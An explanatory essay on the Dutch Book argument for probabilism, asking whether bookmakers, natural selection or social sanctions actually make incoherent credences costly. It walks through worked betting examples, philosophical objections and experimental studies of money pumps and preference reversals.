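# Does the Dutch Book argument need an enforcer? Bookmakers, natural selection and social sanctions as reasons to obey the probability axioms

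## What does the Dutch Book argument say, and where does an enforcer come in?

The Dutch Book argument is used in epistemology and decision theory to defend probabilism, the claim that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. It starts from a mathematical fact about betting. If someone's degrees of belief break those rules, and they consider a bet fair whenever its price matches their degree of belief, then another party can assemble a set of bets that they consider individually fair but that together lose them money however things turn out. Such a set is called a Dutch Book. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek calls arguments of this kind the most famous justification for probabilism.

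Most people, though, will never meet anyone who offers them a Dutch Book. If breaking the probability axioms is bad because it loses money, someone or something has to impose that loss.

### Credences, bets and the three axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for certainty. Credences can't be observed directly. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who devised the Dutch Book argument in the 1920s, considered measuring them by how strongly a person feels convinced, but he gave the idea up because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. He decided instead to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Betting is a convenient action to use because bets have prices.

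A unit bet on a proposition pays 1 (a pound, say) if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. For someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain, a unit bet on rain has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so 0.80 looks like the right price. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring a credence through bets to weighing a lump of iron on a balance. The measurer varies the price until the person is indifferent between buying the bet, selling it and doing neither, and that price gives the credence. The price as a share of the stake is the person's betting quotient.

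A person who expects to buy can cheat by naming a low price, and one who expects to sell can cheat by naming a high one. Donald Gillies describes the standard remedy in *The subjective theory*. Mr B names his betting quotient q for an event, and then Ms A, a psychologist, chooses the stake S. B pays her qS and receives S if the event happens. A may choose a negative stake, which makes B the seller instead of the buyer. Since B cannot tell in advance which he will be, he does best to name the price he believes in. This arrangement is forced betting, in which B must post betting quotients and accept any bet at them. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who reached the same ideas independently, had his students post quotients on Italian football results and invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best.

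The rules of probability come down to three axioms.

1. No credence is below 0.
2. A tautology, meaning a statement that logic alone makes true, such as "it will rain or it will not", has a credence of 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each.

Credences are coherent if they satisfy all three axioms and incoherent otherwise. The axioms apply to a person's credences at a single moment. Under a further rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E should set their new credence in A to their old credence in A given E, which is their old credence in "A and E" divided by their old credence in E.

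### Two losing books

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain. The third axiom would require their credence in "rain or no rain" to be 1.1, but the second requires it to be 1, so the two credences violate the axioms. A bookie, the party who picks the bets and profits from the incoherence, sells this person a unit bet on rain for 0.60 and a unit bet on no rain for 0.50. The person pays 1.10 in total. Exactly one bet will win, and it pays 1, so the person loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If the two credences had added up to less than 1, the bookie would have bought both bets instead of selling them.

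In the second example, a person's credences violate the third axiom directly. Let A be "the home side wins" and B be "the match is a draw", which can't both happen. The person has a credence of 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and only 0.6 in "A or B", where additivity requires 0.7. The bookie sells the person unit bets on A and on B, for 0.30 and 0.40, and buys from them a unit bet on "A or B" for 0.60. The person's gains and losses are as follows.

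| What happens | Bet on A, bought at 0.30 | Bet on B, bought at 0.40 | Bet on "A or B", sold at 0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win (A) | +0.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Draw (B) | −0.30 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Away win (neither) | −0.30 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

Together, the two bets on the left pay out in the same circumstances as a single bet on "A or B". So the person has bought for 0.70 the equivalent of what they sold for 0.60. The bookie can arrange this knowing only the three prices, without any inside knowledge of football.

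Violations of the other axioms are easier to exploit. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a tautology will sell a bet on it for 0.90, though the bet is certain to pay out 1. Someone with a credence of −0.2 in any proposition will pay another person 0.20 to accept a bet on it, and will owe that person a further 1 if the proposition is true.

### The theorem and its converse

The general result, known as the Dutch Book theorem, is that if a set of betting quotients breaks the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those quotients that guarantees a net loss to one side (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*).

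Taken alone, the Dutch Book theorem gives nobody a reason to be coherent, because it doesn't rule out that coherent people are just as exposed to a sure loss. Hájek's analogy is that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but so will everyone who keeps it, so the prospect of death is no argument for keeping it. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny proved independently in 1955. It states that if betting quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

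The proof starts from the fact that a coherent person who pays no more than the expected payoff for each bet never makes a trade with a negative expected value. The expected value of several trades together is the sum of their separate expected values, so it is not negative either. A package of trades that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so there must be at least one case in which the person does not lose.

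Both results have qualifications, though none affects the two examples. Lehman and Kemeny allowed only finitely many bets, and coherent people who break some further rule, such as conditionalization, may be open to other kinds of Dutch book. The word "guarantees" also needs care. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is necessarily true but isn't a tautology of elementary logic, so a person could have a credence of 0.9 in it, satisfy the axioms as listed above, and still sell a bet on it that was certain to lose them money. Philosophers fix this by strengthening the second axiom or by narrowing what counts as a sure loss.

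### What Ramsey and de Finetti thought it showed

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read much of it to a philosophy club in Cambridge. It came out in 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a full account by April 1928 and began publishing in 1930, though philosophers usually cite his long paper of 1937. According to Gillies, de Finetti seems not to have read Ramsey until after the 1937 paper.

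Ramsey's paper contains little about bookmakers. He argued that a person with incoherent credences would violate the laws of rational preference, such as the law that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. (Obeying these laws is called preference consistency. It is a different requirement from coherence of credences, although Ramsey tied the two together.) Such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which Ramsey thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make a book against this person, who "would then stand to lose in any event". He concluded that the laws of probability are laws of consistency that extend formal logic to beliefs held with less than certainty.

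De Finetti gave bets a larger role by identifying a person's credences with their betting quotients. He called the quotients "coherent" if they exposed the person to no sure loss, and then derived the probability axioms as a theorem about coherence. He tied credences to bets because he thought a magnitude needs a procedure for measuring it. Without one, he wrote, a definition never gets beyond "verbal diarrhoea". Like Ramsey, he regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

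De Finetti's approach can also be set up as a game, which Hájek presents in simplified form. A player called the Agent announces her numbers. A second player, the Dutchman, sees them and chooses the stakes, including which side of each bet she takes. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. The Dutchman can always avoid a loss by setting the stakes to zero. He can force a sure loss on the Agent exactly when her numbers are incoherent, but the rules of the game simply assume that such a player exists.

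Lehman reported in 1955 that bookmakers called a book that loses whatever happens a "dutch book", but no one has established why. Peter Wakker notes in *History of the Term Dutch Book* that Ramsey wrote of a book without explaining the term, as if everyone knew it, although ordinary bookmaking language does not imply a profit whatever happens. At a racetrack the bookmaker posts the odds, but in the philosophers' story the victim posts them and the bookmaker chooses the bets.

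### From the theorem to the conclusion

A theorem about bets does not by itself establish a conclusion about rational belief. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz says he knows of no satisfactory statement of how to get from one to the other. Hájek's version of the argument, with the converse theorem added as he recommends, is a good starting point.

1. A person's credences match the prices at which that person would buy or sell bets.
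2. If those prices break the axioms, there is a Dutch Book at those prices, and if they obey the axioms, there is none.
3. If there is a Dutch Book at a person's prices, the person is open to a loss, come what may, at the hands of a bookie.
4. Anyone open to such a loss is irrational.

It follows that incoherent people are irrational. Hájek distinguishes this from the stronger conclusion he thinks probabilists want, which is that incoherent people are *epistemically* irrational. This means that something is wrong with their beliefs themselves, not only with how they manage their money.

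Nobody disputes the mathematics in the second premise, but the first premise has two problems. Schwarz's textbook describes a man who is confident that he will buy no bets today. He should not pay 0.95 for a unit bet on that proposition, since buying it would make the proposition false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a subtler problem to Brian Hedden. For the earlier person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, a bet on rain bought at 0.60 gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.60 if it does not. The usual formula takes the chance of losing to be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0 and the bet is fair. But this person's credence in no rain is 0.5, which makes the expected gain 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = −0.06, so the person should refuse the bet. Insisting that the person finds the price fair assumes that credences in a proposition and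 its negation add up to 1, which is a good part of what the argument was meant to prove.

The third premise also depends on the package principle, the assumption that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. A man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might be willing to risk 2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both. The assumption matters little when the stakes are very small.

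The most important gap here is that the theorem's "sure loss" is a loss only if the person places the bets and someone settles them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states explicitly. The theorem establishes that a certain combination of contracts exists in the abstract. For an incoherent person to end up poorer, someone has to offer that combination, the person has to accept it, and someone has to collect. If the bookie in the football example takes the opposite side of all three bets, the incoherent person gains 0.10 in every case. The mathematics works equally well for the gain and the loss, so only the other party's motive determines which one occurs.

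Hájek doubts that the mere possibility of losing to a bookie is enough to support the argument. Going to Venice exposes a traveller to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, and staying at home removes it, but this is hardly a reason to stay at home. How much the danger should count depends on how likely the traveller thinks it is. Most people rightly believe that their neighbourhood is free of predatory bookies, and probabilism is a thesis about the form of a person's credences, so it should not require them to believe otherwise. David Christensen (1996) argues in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that his exposure to a Dutch Book is not a practical liability at all, because there are no clever bookies who know his credences and can compel him to bet. He defends what is now called a depragmatized reading, on which a Dutch Book reveals a defect in the credences themselves, whether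 or not the person loses money.

### Candidates for the job

If the loss is meant to be real, the argument needs an enforcer, something that makes people suffer for being incoherent. There are three serious candidates. A bookie would find incoherent people, sell them the losing combination of bets and keep the proceeds. Natural selection would enforce coherence without anyone arranging bets, if creatures that act on incoherent credences leave fewer descendants than creatures that act on coherent ones. A community would impose sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a rule, ranging from criticism to exclusion.

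Ramsey gave a reason to look beyond the bookmaker. He wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". A traveller who goes to the station, for example, bets that the train will run. On this view, people bet all day without a bookmaker, and they stake time, food and safety. It doesn't follow that everyday life ever combines those bets into a *Dutch Book*.

Five questions help in comparing the candidates.

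1. *Does the enforcer exist?* A bookie who might turn up costs nobody anything. There has to be evidence of a cost that incoherent people or creatures really bear, and bear often enough to matter.

2. *Does the cost fall on incoherence, or on something else?* A bookie who already knows the result of a race can take money from a perfectly coherent bettor. Hájek's point about such a bookie is that superior knowledge lets him win in the circumstances that actually hold, but not in all possible circumstances. What is special about a Dutch Book is that the victim could have worked out the loss from the prices alone. A penalty for being ill-informed or unlucky may be severe, and it still gives no support to the axioms.

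3. *Does it reach all credences?* Probabilism covers every proposition a person has a view on. Gillies, who is generally friendly to betting as a measure of belief, makes an exception for universal laws of nature. A buyer of a bet on such a law could wait for ever, because no run of observations would finally establish it. Beliefs about the remote past or about distant galaxies raise a similar worry, and an enforcer that touches only beliefs with a quick practical payoff would leave a great deal of incoherence alone.

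4. *Does it give the person a reason to comply?* The person must have some grounds for expecting the cost and some way of avoiding it by becoming coherent. The cost must also be worth avoiding. Hájek notes that a certain loss of one penny is much better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, so a sure loss is not automatically the worst thing on offer.

5. *Is that reason about belief, or only about conduct?* The 2019 essay *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes the general strategy of judging states of mind by the choices they lead to, as one knows a tree by its fruit. The danger is that the fruit may belong to the surroundings and not to the tree. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures anyone whose credences break the axioms. With such a force on patrol, everyone would have an excellent reason to be coherent. But if someone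 offered a million pounds for believing that the moon is made of cheese, to take Schwarz's example, there would be an excellent reason to believe that too.

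## Could a real bookmaker make incoherence costly?

To take money from incoherent people, a bookie needs five things.

1. He has to know the person's credences, or at least the prices at which the person will bet.
2. He has to get the person to bet.
3. He has to choose which side of each bet the person takes.
4. Someone has to establish which bets have won.
5. Whoever owes money has to pay it.

An ordinary high-street bookmaker can't choose sides as the Dutch Book argument requires, because he posts the odds himself and his customers can normally only buy bets. Suppose he sells unit bets on each of the two players in a tennis match for 0.55. A customer with a credence of 0.6 in each player winning buys both bets, pays 1.10 and gets back 1. But a customer with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 buys only one bet, and a customer with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 buys neither. All three are incoherent, but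 only the first suffers a sure loss. To guarantee that the other two lose, the bookmaker would have to set his prices to suit each customer and buy bets as well as sell them.

### Finding out the prices

Hájek points out that a bookie does not need to know a person's prices to sell them a losing combination of bets. Even a bumbling or kindly bookie might do so by accident. But an enforcer has to impose losses regularly, and for that the bookie needs to know the prices.

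A bookmaker could ask a person for their betting prices, but the Dutch Book argument assumes that the person will name a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. *Subjective probabilities and betting quotients* (1989) calls this hardly plausible in practice. Most people want more for selling a bet than they would pay to buy it, and they can have a good reason. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, models two bettors who may each know something the other doesn't. Even bettors who maximise expected utility in the standard way keep a gap between their buying and selling prices, because the other side's willingness to trade is evidence about the bet.

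The gap between a person's buying and selling prices can be large. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and meets a stranger who wants to bet. They think there is a 50% chance that the stranger knows whether it will rain. If the stranger knows, he sells bets on rain when it will be dry and buys them when it will be wet. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If the stranger offers to sell, the person's credence in rain should fall to 1 in 3 (0.15 ÷ 0.45). If he offers to buy, it should rise to about 0.82 (0.45 ÷ 0.55). So this person should buy for no more than 0.33 and sell for no less than 0.82.

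A much smaller gap is enough to protect the incoherent person from the rain example, who has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. If they insist on a margin of 0.05, they will pay at most 0.55 and 0.45 for the two bets, so a bookie who sells them both bets takes in at most 1.00 and pays out 1.00. Hájek notes that, at the extreme, someone who never pays more than 0 for a unit bet and never sells one for less than 1 is immune to every Dutch Book. He also cites a 1961 result by the statistician C. A. B. Smith that separate buying and selling prices can avoid a sure loss and still break the probability axioms.

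### Making the person bet

People can also refuse to bet, even at a price they like. Ramsey noticed that people are reluctant to bother with trifles, so very small stakes won't tempt them. Large stakes cause worry, and losing them may have further bad consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests there may be a range in between where money is a reasonable measure of what a bet is worth, but a bookie who has to stay within that range has fewer opportunities.

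In 1976 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to get round the problem that a person can refuse to bet. They started from forced betting, where the opponent picks the sides and the person must accept. They argued that incoherence is irrational in this situation, and that whatever is irrational there is irrational everywhere.

Forcing an incoherent person to bet lets the opponent choose the sides, but the person loses nothing if the opponent is generous or can't work out how to exploit the quotients. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes forced betting from competitive betting, in which each side tries to maximise its own gain. A person who must bet against a skilled opponent who is trying to win should post coherent quotients. If the person may refuse to bet, even that opponent can't make them lose.

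Even under both conditions, the threat applies to the betting quotients people post, not to their credences. The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 can escape the Dutch Book by posting 0.55 and 0.45 while keeping the same credences. Kennedy and Chihara (1979), in *The Dutch book argument*, give an example in which the best quotients to post differ from the credences that the evidence supports. In their example, someone knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but doesn't know which.

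Suppose L is a formula of propositional logic so long that Maria can't work it out. She knows that it is either a tautology or a contradiction. A colleague who is usually right thinks it is a tautology, so Maria has a credence of 0.7 in L. This is incoherent in either case, since the axioms require a credence of 1 in a tautology and 0 in a contradiction. Now someone forces her to post a quotient q for a unit bet on L, against an opponent who knows the answer. If L is true, the opponent buys the bet from her for q and collects 1, so she loses 1 − q. If L is false, the opponent sells her the bet for q and it never pays, so she loses q. By her own lights, her expected loss is

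0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q.

Her expected loss is 0.42 if she posts her real credence of 0.7, and 0.30 if she posts 1. Any quotient strictly between 0 and 1 is certain to lose her something, whereas a quotient of 1 gives her, as she sees it, a 70% chance of losing nothing. She should therefore post 1, even though her evidence doesn't justify being certain of L.

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz (1980) with the same general conclusion, that having incoherent credences need not be irrational even where posting incoherent quotients is. The philosopher Brian Skyrms cites their analysis in *Coherence* when he warns that a general theory of what odds to post would be extremely complicated. The best odds depend on who is likely to bet and how. They can be far from the credences of the person posting them, and in some situations they are incoherent.

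*In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (1985) answers the Kennedy and Chihara case by adding to forced betting the condition that the opponent, when he chooses sides, must not know anything relevant that the person doesn't. An opponent who can't tell whether L is true can't be sure of choosing the winning side, so Maria no longer has the same reason to post 1. This preserves the link between quotients and credences, but it also means the opponent can't reliably punish her for a credence of 0.7 in L, which the second axiom forbids.

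Jackson and Pargetter's second step, from forced betting to ordinary life, is even harder to defend. Their argument gives people a reason to prepare for a skilled opponent only when they expect to face one.

### Dutch Books and Czech Books

The discussion so far has assumed a bookie who picks the sides that hurt the person. If the sides are reversed, as in the football example, the person gains whatever happens. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech Book and uses it to parody the Dutch Book argument. His parody concludes that everyone ought to be incoherent, because incoherent people are open to a sure gain and coherent people are not.

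If the person regards every bet being considered as exactly fair, the parody is as good as the original. Each fair bet has an expected value of zero for a coherent person, so no package of them can guarantee a gain or a loss. If a package guarantees an incoherent person a loss, taking the other side of every bet in it guarantees that person a gain.

Hájek's repair is to let people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Take someone with coherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. They regard 0.60 as a fair price for a bet on rain, so they will certainly take it at 0.55. If someone offers them rain at 0.55 and no rain at 0.35, they buy both for 0.90 and collect 1 whatever the weather. Coherent people can therefore make sure gains too, and the parody loses its premise that only incoherent people can. The original argument keeps its premise, because the converse theorem still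 protects coherent people from a sure loss. (Both arguments depend on the package principle.)

This restores the difference between coherent and incoherent people that the Dutch Book argument relies on, since only incoherent people are open to sure losses, but it doesn't make a loss more likely. Skyrms imagines someone who will face only one bettor and knows that this bettor always runs the Dutch Book in reverse, "pumping gold into your treasury instead of out". That person would do well to post incoherent odds. Skyrms calls the case absurd, and people who offer strangers free money are certainly rare. But there also has to be a bookie who wants to profit, and the repair gives no reason to think there is one.

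### Spotting the losing combination

A bookie who knows someone's prices still has to work out how to exploit them. The arithmetic is easy with two or three propositions, but with many it can become too hard for any bookie.

Suppose someone is certain of each of these statements: "Carl or Dina is at home", "Carl is not at home" and "Dina is not at home". For each statement, the bookie sells them a bet that costs 1 and pays 1 if the statement is true. They pay 3 in total and lose at least 1, because the statements can't all be true and so at most two of the bets win.

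Computer scientists study the general version as the satisfiability problem. Each clause in a list consists of basic statements, their negations, or both, joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the basic statements makes every clause true. Any such list can be turned into a question about Dutch Books by imagining a person who has a credence of 1 in every clause.

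- If some assignment makes all the clauses true, the person is coherent. Their credences match a probability function that gives that assignment a probability of 1.
- If no assignment does, the person is incoherent. With m clauses, the bookie sells them m unit bets for 1 each. At most m − 1 of the bets can win, so the person loses at least 1.

A quick method for telling whether any given set of credences is open to a Dutch Book would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every possibility soon takes too long, because 50 basic statements allow 2⁵⁰ assignments of true and false, which is more than a thousand trillion. The problem is even harder in logic with "all" and "some", where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical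 truth.

This result concerns the hardest cases. A bookie can ignore those and look for people with credences like 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, but he will miss a lot of incoherence that depends on the logical relations among many beliefs. Someone who wants to become coherent to escape the bookie faces the same obstacle, and may have no practical way to check whether they have succeeded.

### Bets that nobody can settle

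The bookie also needs an agreed way to find out who has won. As noted earlier, someone who buys a bet on a universal law of nature might wait for ever for it to be settled, and the same can happen with bets on mathematics. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* takes from the paper *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* the point that Dutch Book arguments assume every bet will eventually be decided, although nobody may ever prove or disprove an open conjecture.

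Which prices are safe from a Dutch Book depends on when the bets pay. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in a conjecture and 0.3 in its negation. In the standard Dutch Book, the bookie buys both bets for a total of 0.60 and collects 1 when one of them pays. But if each bet pays only when somebody proves the claim it is on, and nobody ever proves either, the bookie loses the 0.60.

Unsettled bets also weaken the Dutch Book argument for the additivity axiom. If the evidence establishes that one of two brothers fired a shot but never establishes which, a bet on "one of the brothers did it" pays, but a bet on either brother alone does not. Someone might value the bet on "one of them" at 0.90 and the bet on each brother at 0.30, although additivity requires the first figure to be 0.60. To exploit the difference, the bookie sells the person the bet on "one of them" for 0.90 and buys the other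 two for 0.30 each, which leaves the person 0.30 down at the start. If the culprit is identified, the payments cancel out and the person stays 0.30 down. But if the evidence shows only that it was one of the brothers, the person collects 1, owes nothing and ends up 0.70 ahead, so the bookie can no longer guarantee the person a loss.

The bookie can still punish the opposite mistake. If the person valued the bet on "one of them" at only 0.50, the bookie would buy that bet from them and sell them the separate bets for 0.60. They would then lose at least 0.10, because whenever a bet on one brother pays, so does the bet on "one of them". The equation in the third axiom thus becomes an inequality. When A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the credences in A and in B.

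In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), Brian Weatherson responds by changing the logic. According to Hájek, Weatherson argues that the outcomes of the bets in a Dutch Book argument must be verified, and that the right logic for such bets is intuitionistic. In intuitionistic logic, asserting "A or B" requires a way of establishing A or a way of establishing B. "A or not A" is therefore not a general law, and credences in A and not-A may add up to less than 1. Weatherson sets out probability axioms based on this logic and gives a Dutch Book argument for them. So if the case for the axioms rests on the bookie's power to collect, it supports different axioms from the ones probabilists usually defend.

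Even a bet that someone will settle may take a long time to pay out. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Darrell Rowbottom (2007) with pointing out that a seller receives money at once and pays out later, if at all, while a buyer does the reverse. Suppose a person's credences in an event and its negation add up to 0.98, and the bookie buys both bets from them at that price a year before the result. The person will owe 1 at the end of the year, which looks like a sure loss of 0.02. But if they invest the 0.98 at 3% interest, they will have about 1.009 by then, which is more than they owe.

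### Making people pay

Skyrms opens *Coherence* with a "very rich and reliable bookie", and the story requires him to be both. The bookie is the incoherent one here, and his customer exploits him. He sets a price of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound if the horse Stewball wins, and the same price on a matching contract for another horse, Molly. But he sets a price of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer buys the two separate contracts for two ounces, sells him the combined one for four and gains two ounces. The customer can then repeat the trade at double the scale, and keep going.

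The customer's two-ounce gain is safe only if the bookie pays his debts. If Stewball wins, the bookie and the customer owe each other a pound of gold, which is 12 troy ounces. If the customer pays and the bookie doesn't, the customer loses ten ounces instead of gaining two. A small certain profit from a Dutch Book can depend on much larger debts in both directions, which cancel out only if both sides pay.

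Doubts about payment also lower the prices people will pay for bets. Suppose the person in the rain example thinks there is a 90% chance that the bookie will pay out on a winning bet, whatever the weather. A bet on rain is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to them and a bet on no rain is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so they will pay at most 0.99 for both. An honest bookie who sells both at those prices pays out 1 and loses 0.01. A little distrust therefore removes the Dutch Book, even though the person's credences about the weather are still incoherent.

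Someone therefore has to make both sides pay, and the bookie can't do it alone. Courts are the obvious candidate, but the Gaming Act 1845 made bets unenforceable in English courts. This remained the general rule until September 2007, when the relevant part of the Gambling Act 2005 took effect. During that time, bookmakers and their customers relied largely on reputation, since a person known for not paying would struggle to find anyone to bet with.

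The bookie thus depends on another enforcer, either a legal system or a community that shuns people who don't pay. This enforcer penalizes people for refusing to pay a losing bet, whether or not they are coherent, so an incoherent person who never bets avoids the penalties.

### How much is there to take?

Even a bookie who has everything he needs must find the business worth his time. A sure loss of 0.10 is hard to judge on its own, because multiplying all the stakes by 1,000 raises it to 100 without changing the person's credences. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld therefore measure incoherence as a rate, dividing the sure loss by the money that one side or the other puts at risk.

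In the rain example, the person pays 0.60 and 0.50, putting 1.10 at risk. The bookie puts 0.90 at risk, since he could lose 0.40 on the first bet and 0.50 on the second. The guaranteed loss of 0.10 is about 9% of the person's money, 11% of the bookie's, and 5% of the total stakes of 2. In the earlier football example, the bookie needs three unit bets to extract the same 0.10, so the loss is only 3.3% of the total stakes.

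The choice of measure matters when someone is incoherent about several things. Suppose the person in the rain example also has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in a candidate's winning and not winning an election. The bookie can now take 0.20 from four unit bets, which is still 5% of the total stakes, so the rate of loss is unchanged despite the second mistake. To measure a person's overall incoherence, the philosopher Julia Staffel favours limiting the stake on each proposition to 1 and finding the largest guaranteed loss. On this measure the person scores 0.10 for the weather alone and 0.20 for the weather and the election together. The score also equals the smallest total change in credences that would make the person coherent. For the weather, lowering the credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.5 would be enough.

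These measures put a limit on what the bookie can afford to spend. If finding this person, arranging the bets and collecting the money costs him more than 5% of the total stakes, he makes no profit. Someone with credences of 0.51 and 0.50 would yield only 0.5%. Small amounts of incoherence are therefore safe from any bookie with ordinary overheads, unless he can repeat the trade cheaply. (Experimenters have built such traders in the laboratory.)

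### Life as a series of bets

*Dutch Books and Decision Theory* offers a reply that needs no bookmaker. It accepts that a person can decline an explicit wager, but points out that one can read every decision as a forced choice among wagers. The standard example is Ramsey's traveller, who bets that the train will run by going to the station. Ramsey added that without enough confidence in the train the traveller would decline the bet and stay at home, but staying at home is also a gamble. If the traveller values the journey at 10 and the walk to the station at −2, going gains 8 if the train runs and loses 2 if it doesn't. Staying at home avoids the risk of losing 2 but gives up the chance of gaining 8. The traveller has to do one or the other, and should go if their credence that the train will run is above 0.2.

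Bets of this kind avoid several of the bookie's problems. Nobody has to discover the traveller's credences or force them to choose. Whether the train arrives settles the bet, and no court has to make the traveller bear the loss.

In ordinary life, nobody selects the bets that people face. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. A bookie would sell him a bet on the first claim for 0.60 and buy a bet on the second from him for 0.30. Joachim would lose at least 0.30, because the first claim can't be true unless the second is. Without a bookie, he might well do something that resembles buying the first bet, such as travelling to hear Sarah speak about both subjects. But nothing ensures that he will also get an opportunity that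 resembles selling the second, at a price he would accept and with a matching stake.

A simple model shows how much difference the selection makes. Each day, the person in the rain example can pay to prepare for rain, which brings a benefit of 1 if it rains, and can pay separately to prepare for dry weather, which brings a benefit of 1 if it doesn't. The two costs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The person prepares for rain whenever that costs less than 0.60, and for dry weather whenever that costs less than 0.50. They suffer a sure loss only if they do both and the costs add up to more than 1. This happens with probability ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or about once in 200 days, and the average loss on those days is about 0.03. A bookie would set the costs at 0.60 and 0.50, or just below, and take about 0.10 every day.

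In this model, the incoherent person still does worse than someone with coherent credences of 0.55 and 0.45, by an average of 0.0025 a day, whether the days turn out wet or dry. That is a fortieth of what the bookie would take. Being wrong about the weather can lead to a much larger shortfall. If it rains on 55% of days, a coherent person with credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain falls short of the best possible average by 0.0625 a day, which is 25 times the incoherent person's shortfall.

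## What happens when people or markets meet someone who can exploit them?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people break some rule of consistency, but few have checked whether anyone could use this to take the participants' money. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the literature for studies that did.

Arkes and colleagues first examined the money pump, in which a trader exploits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If that person will pay a little for each swap to an option they prefer, the trader can lead them round the circle, collecting a payment at every step until their money runs out. Arkes and colleagues searched a large database of academic articles for "money pump" or "Dutch book" in combination with "transitivity" or "intransitivity". None of the 107 articles they found demonstrated even one person being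 exploited repeatedly in this way.

The search is weaker evidence about credences than the phrase "Dutch Book" suggests. Transitivity is a consistency rule for preferences, so an experimenter who ran a Dutch Book against people with incoherent credences would have had no particular reason to mention it, and the search could easily have missed the experiment.

Searches on two other kinds of inconsistent choice covered several hundred more articles and found almost no evidence of harm. In October 2011 one of the three also asked about 1,000 researchers on a judgment and decision making mailing list for cases in which incoherence had left people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, and only one of the new ones seemed worth a closer look. Arkes and colleagues don't conclude that inconsistency is harmless, because researchers may have assumed the harm and never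 measured it, or measured it, found none and not published the result.

### Exploiting a preference reversal

The experimenters who did take people's money were studying preference reversals. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Psychologists have used this pair of bets since 1971:

- The "P bet" gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1.
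- The "$ bet" gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50.

Each bet is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the P bet, yet ask for more money to sell the $ bet. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the usual explanation, that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and don't lower it enough to allow for the poor odds. The prize has less influence when they choose between the bets.

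Arkes and colleagues give an example of how to exploit inconsistent preferences. A woman with $2 prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B but values A at $3 and B at $5.

| Trade | Ticket she holds | Her cash |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | $2 |
| She buys B for $5 | B | −$3 |
| She swaps B for A, which she prefers | A | −$3 |
| She sells A for $3 | None | $0 |

She has lost $2, the difference between her two prices, and the trader can start again. But the example assumes she would buy B for $5, when $5 is the lowest price at which she would sell it. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, so she might pay only $2.50 for B, and then the same three trades would leave her 50 cents better off.

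### Four experiments with a trader

Among 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they break, Arkes and colleagues found four studies that tested whether reversals leave people worse off. All four used arbitrage, which means profiting from a mismatch between prices, as the trader does here.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, found that arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%. It didn't make reversals less frequent, though they were infrequent to begin with. Participants apparently kept contradicting themselves, but by smaller amounts.

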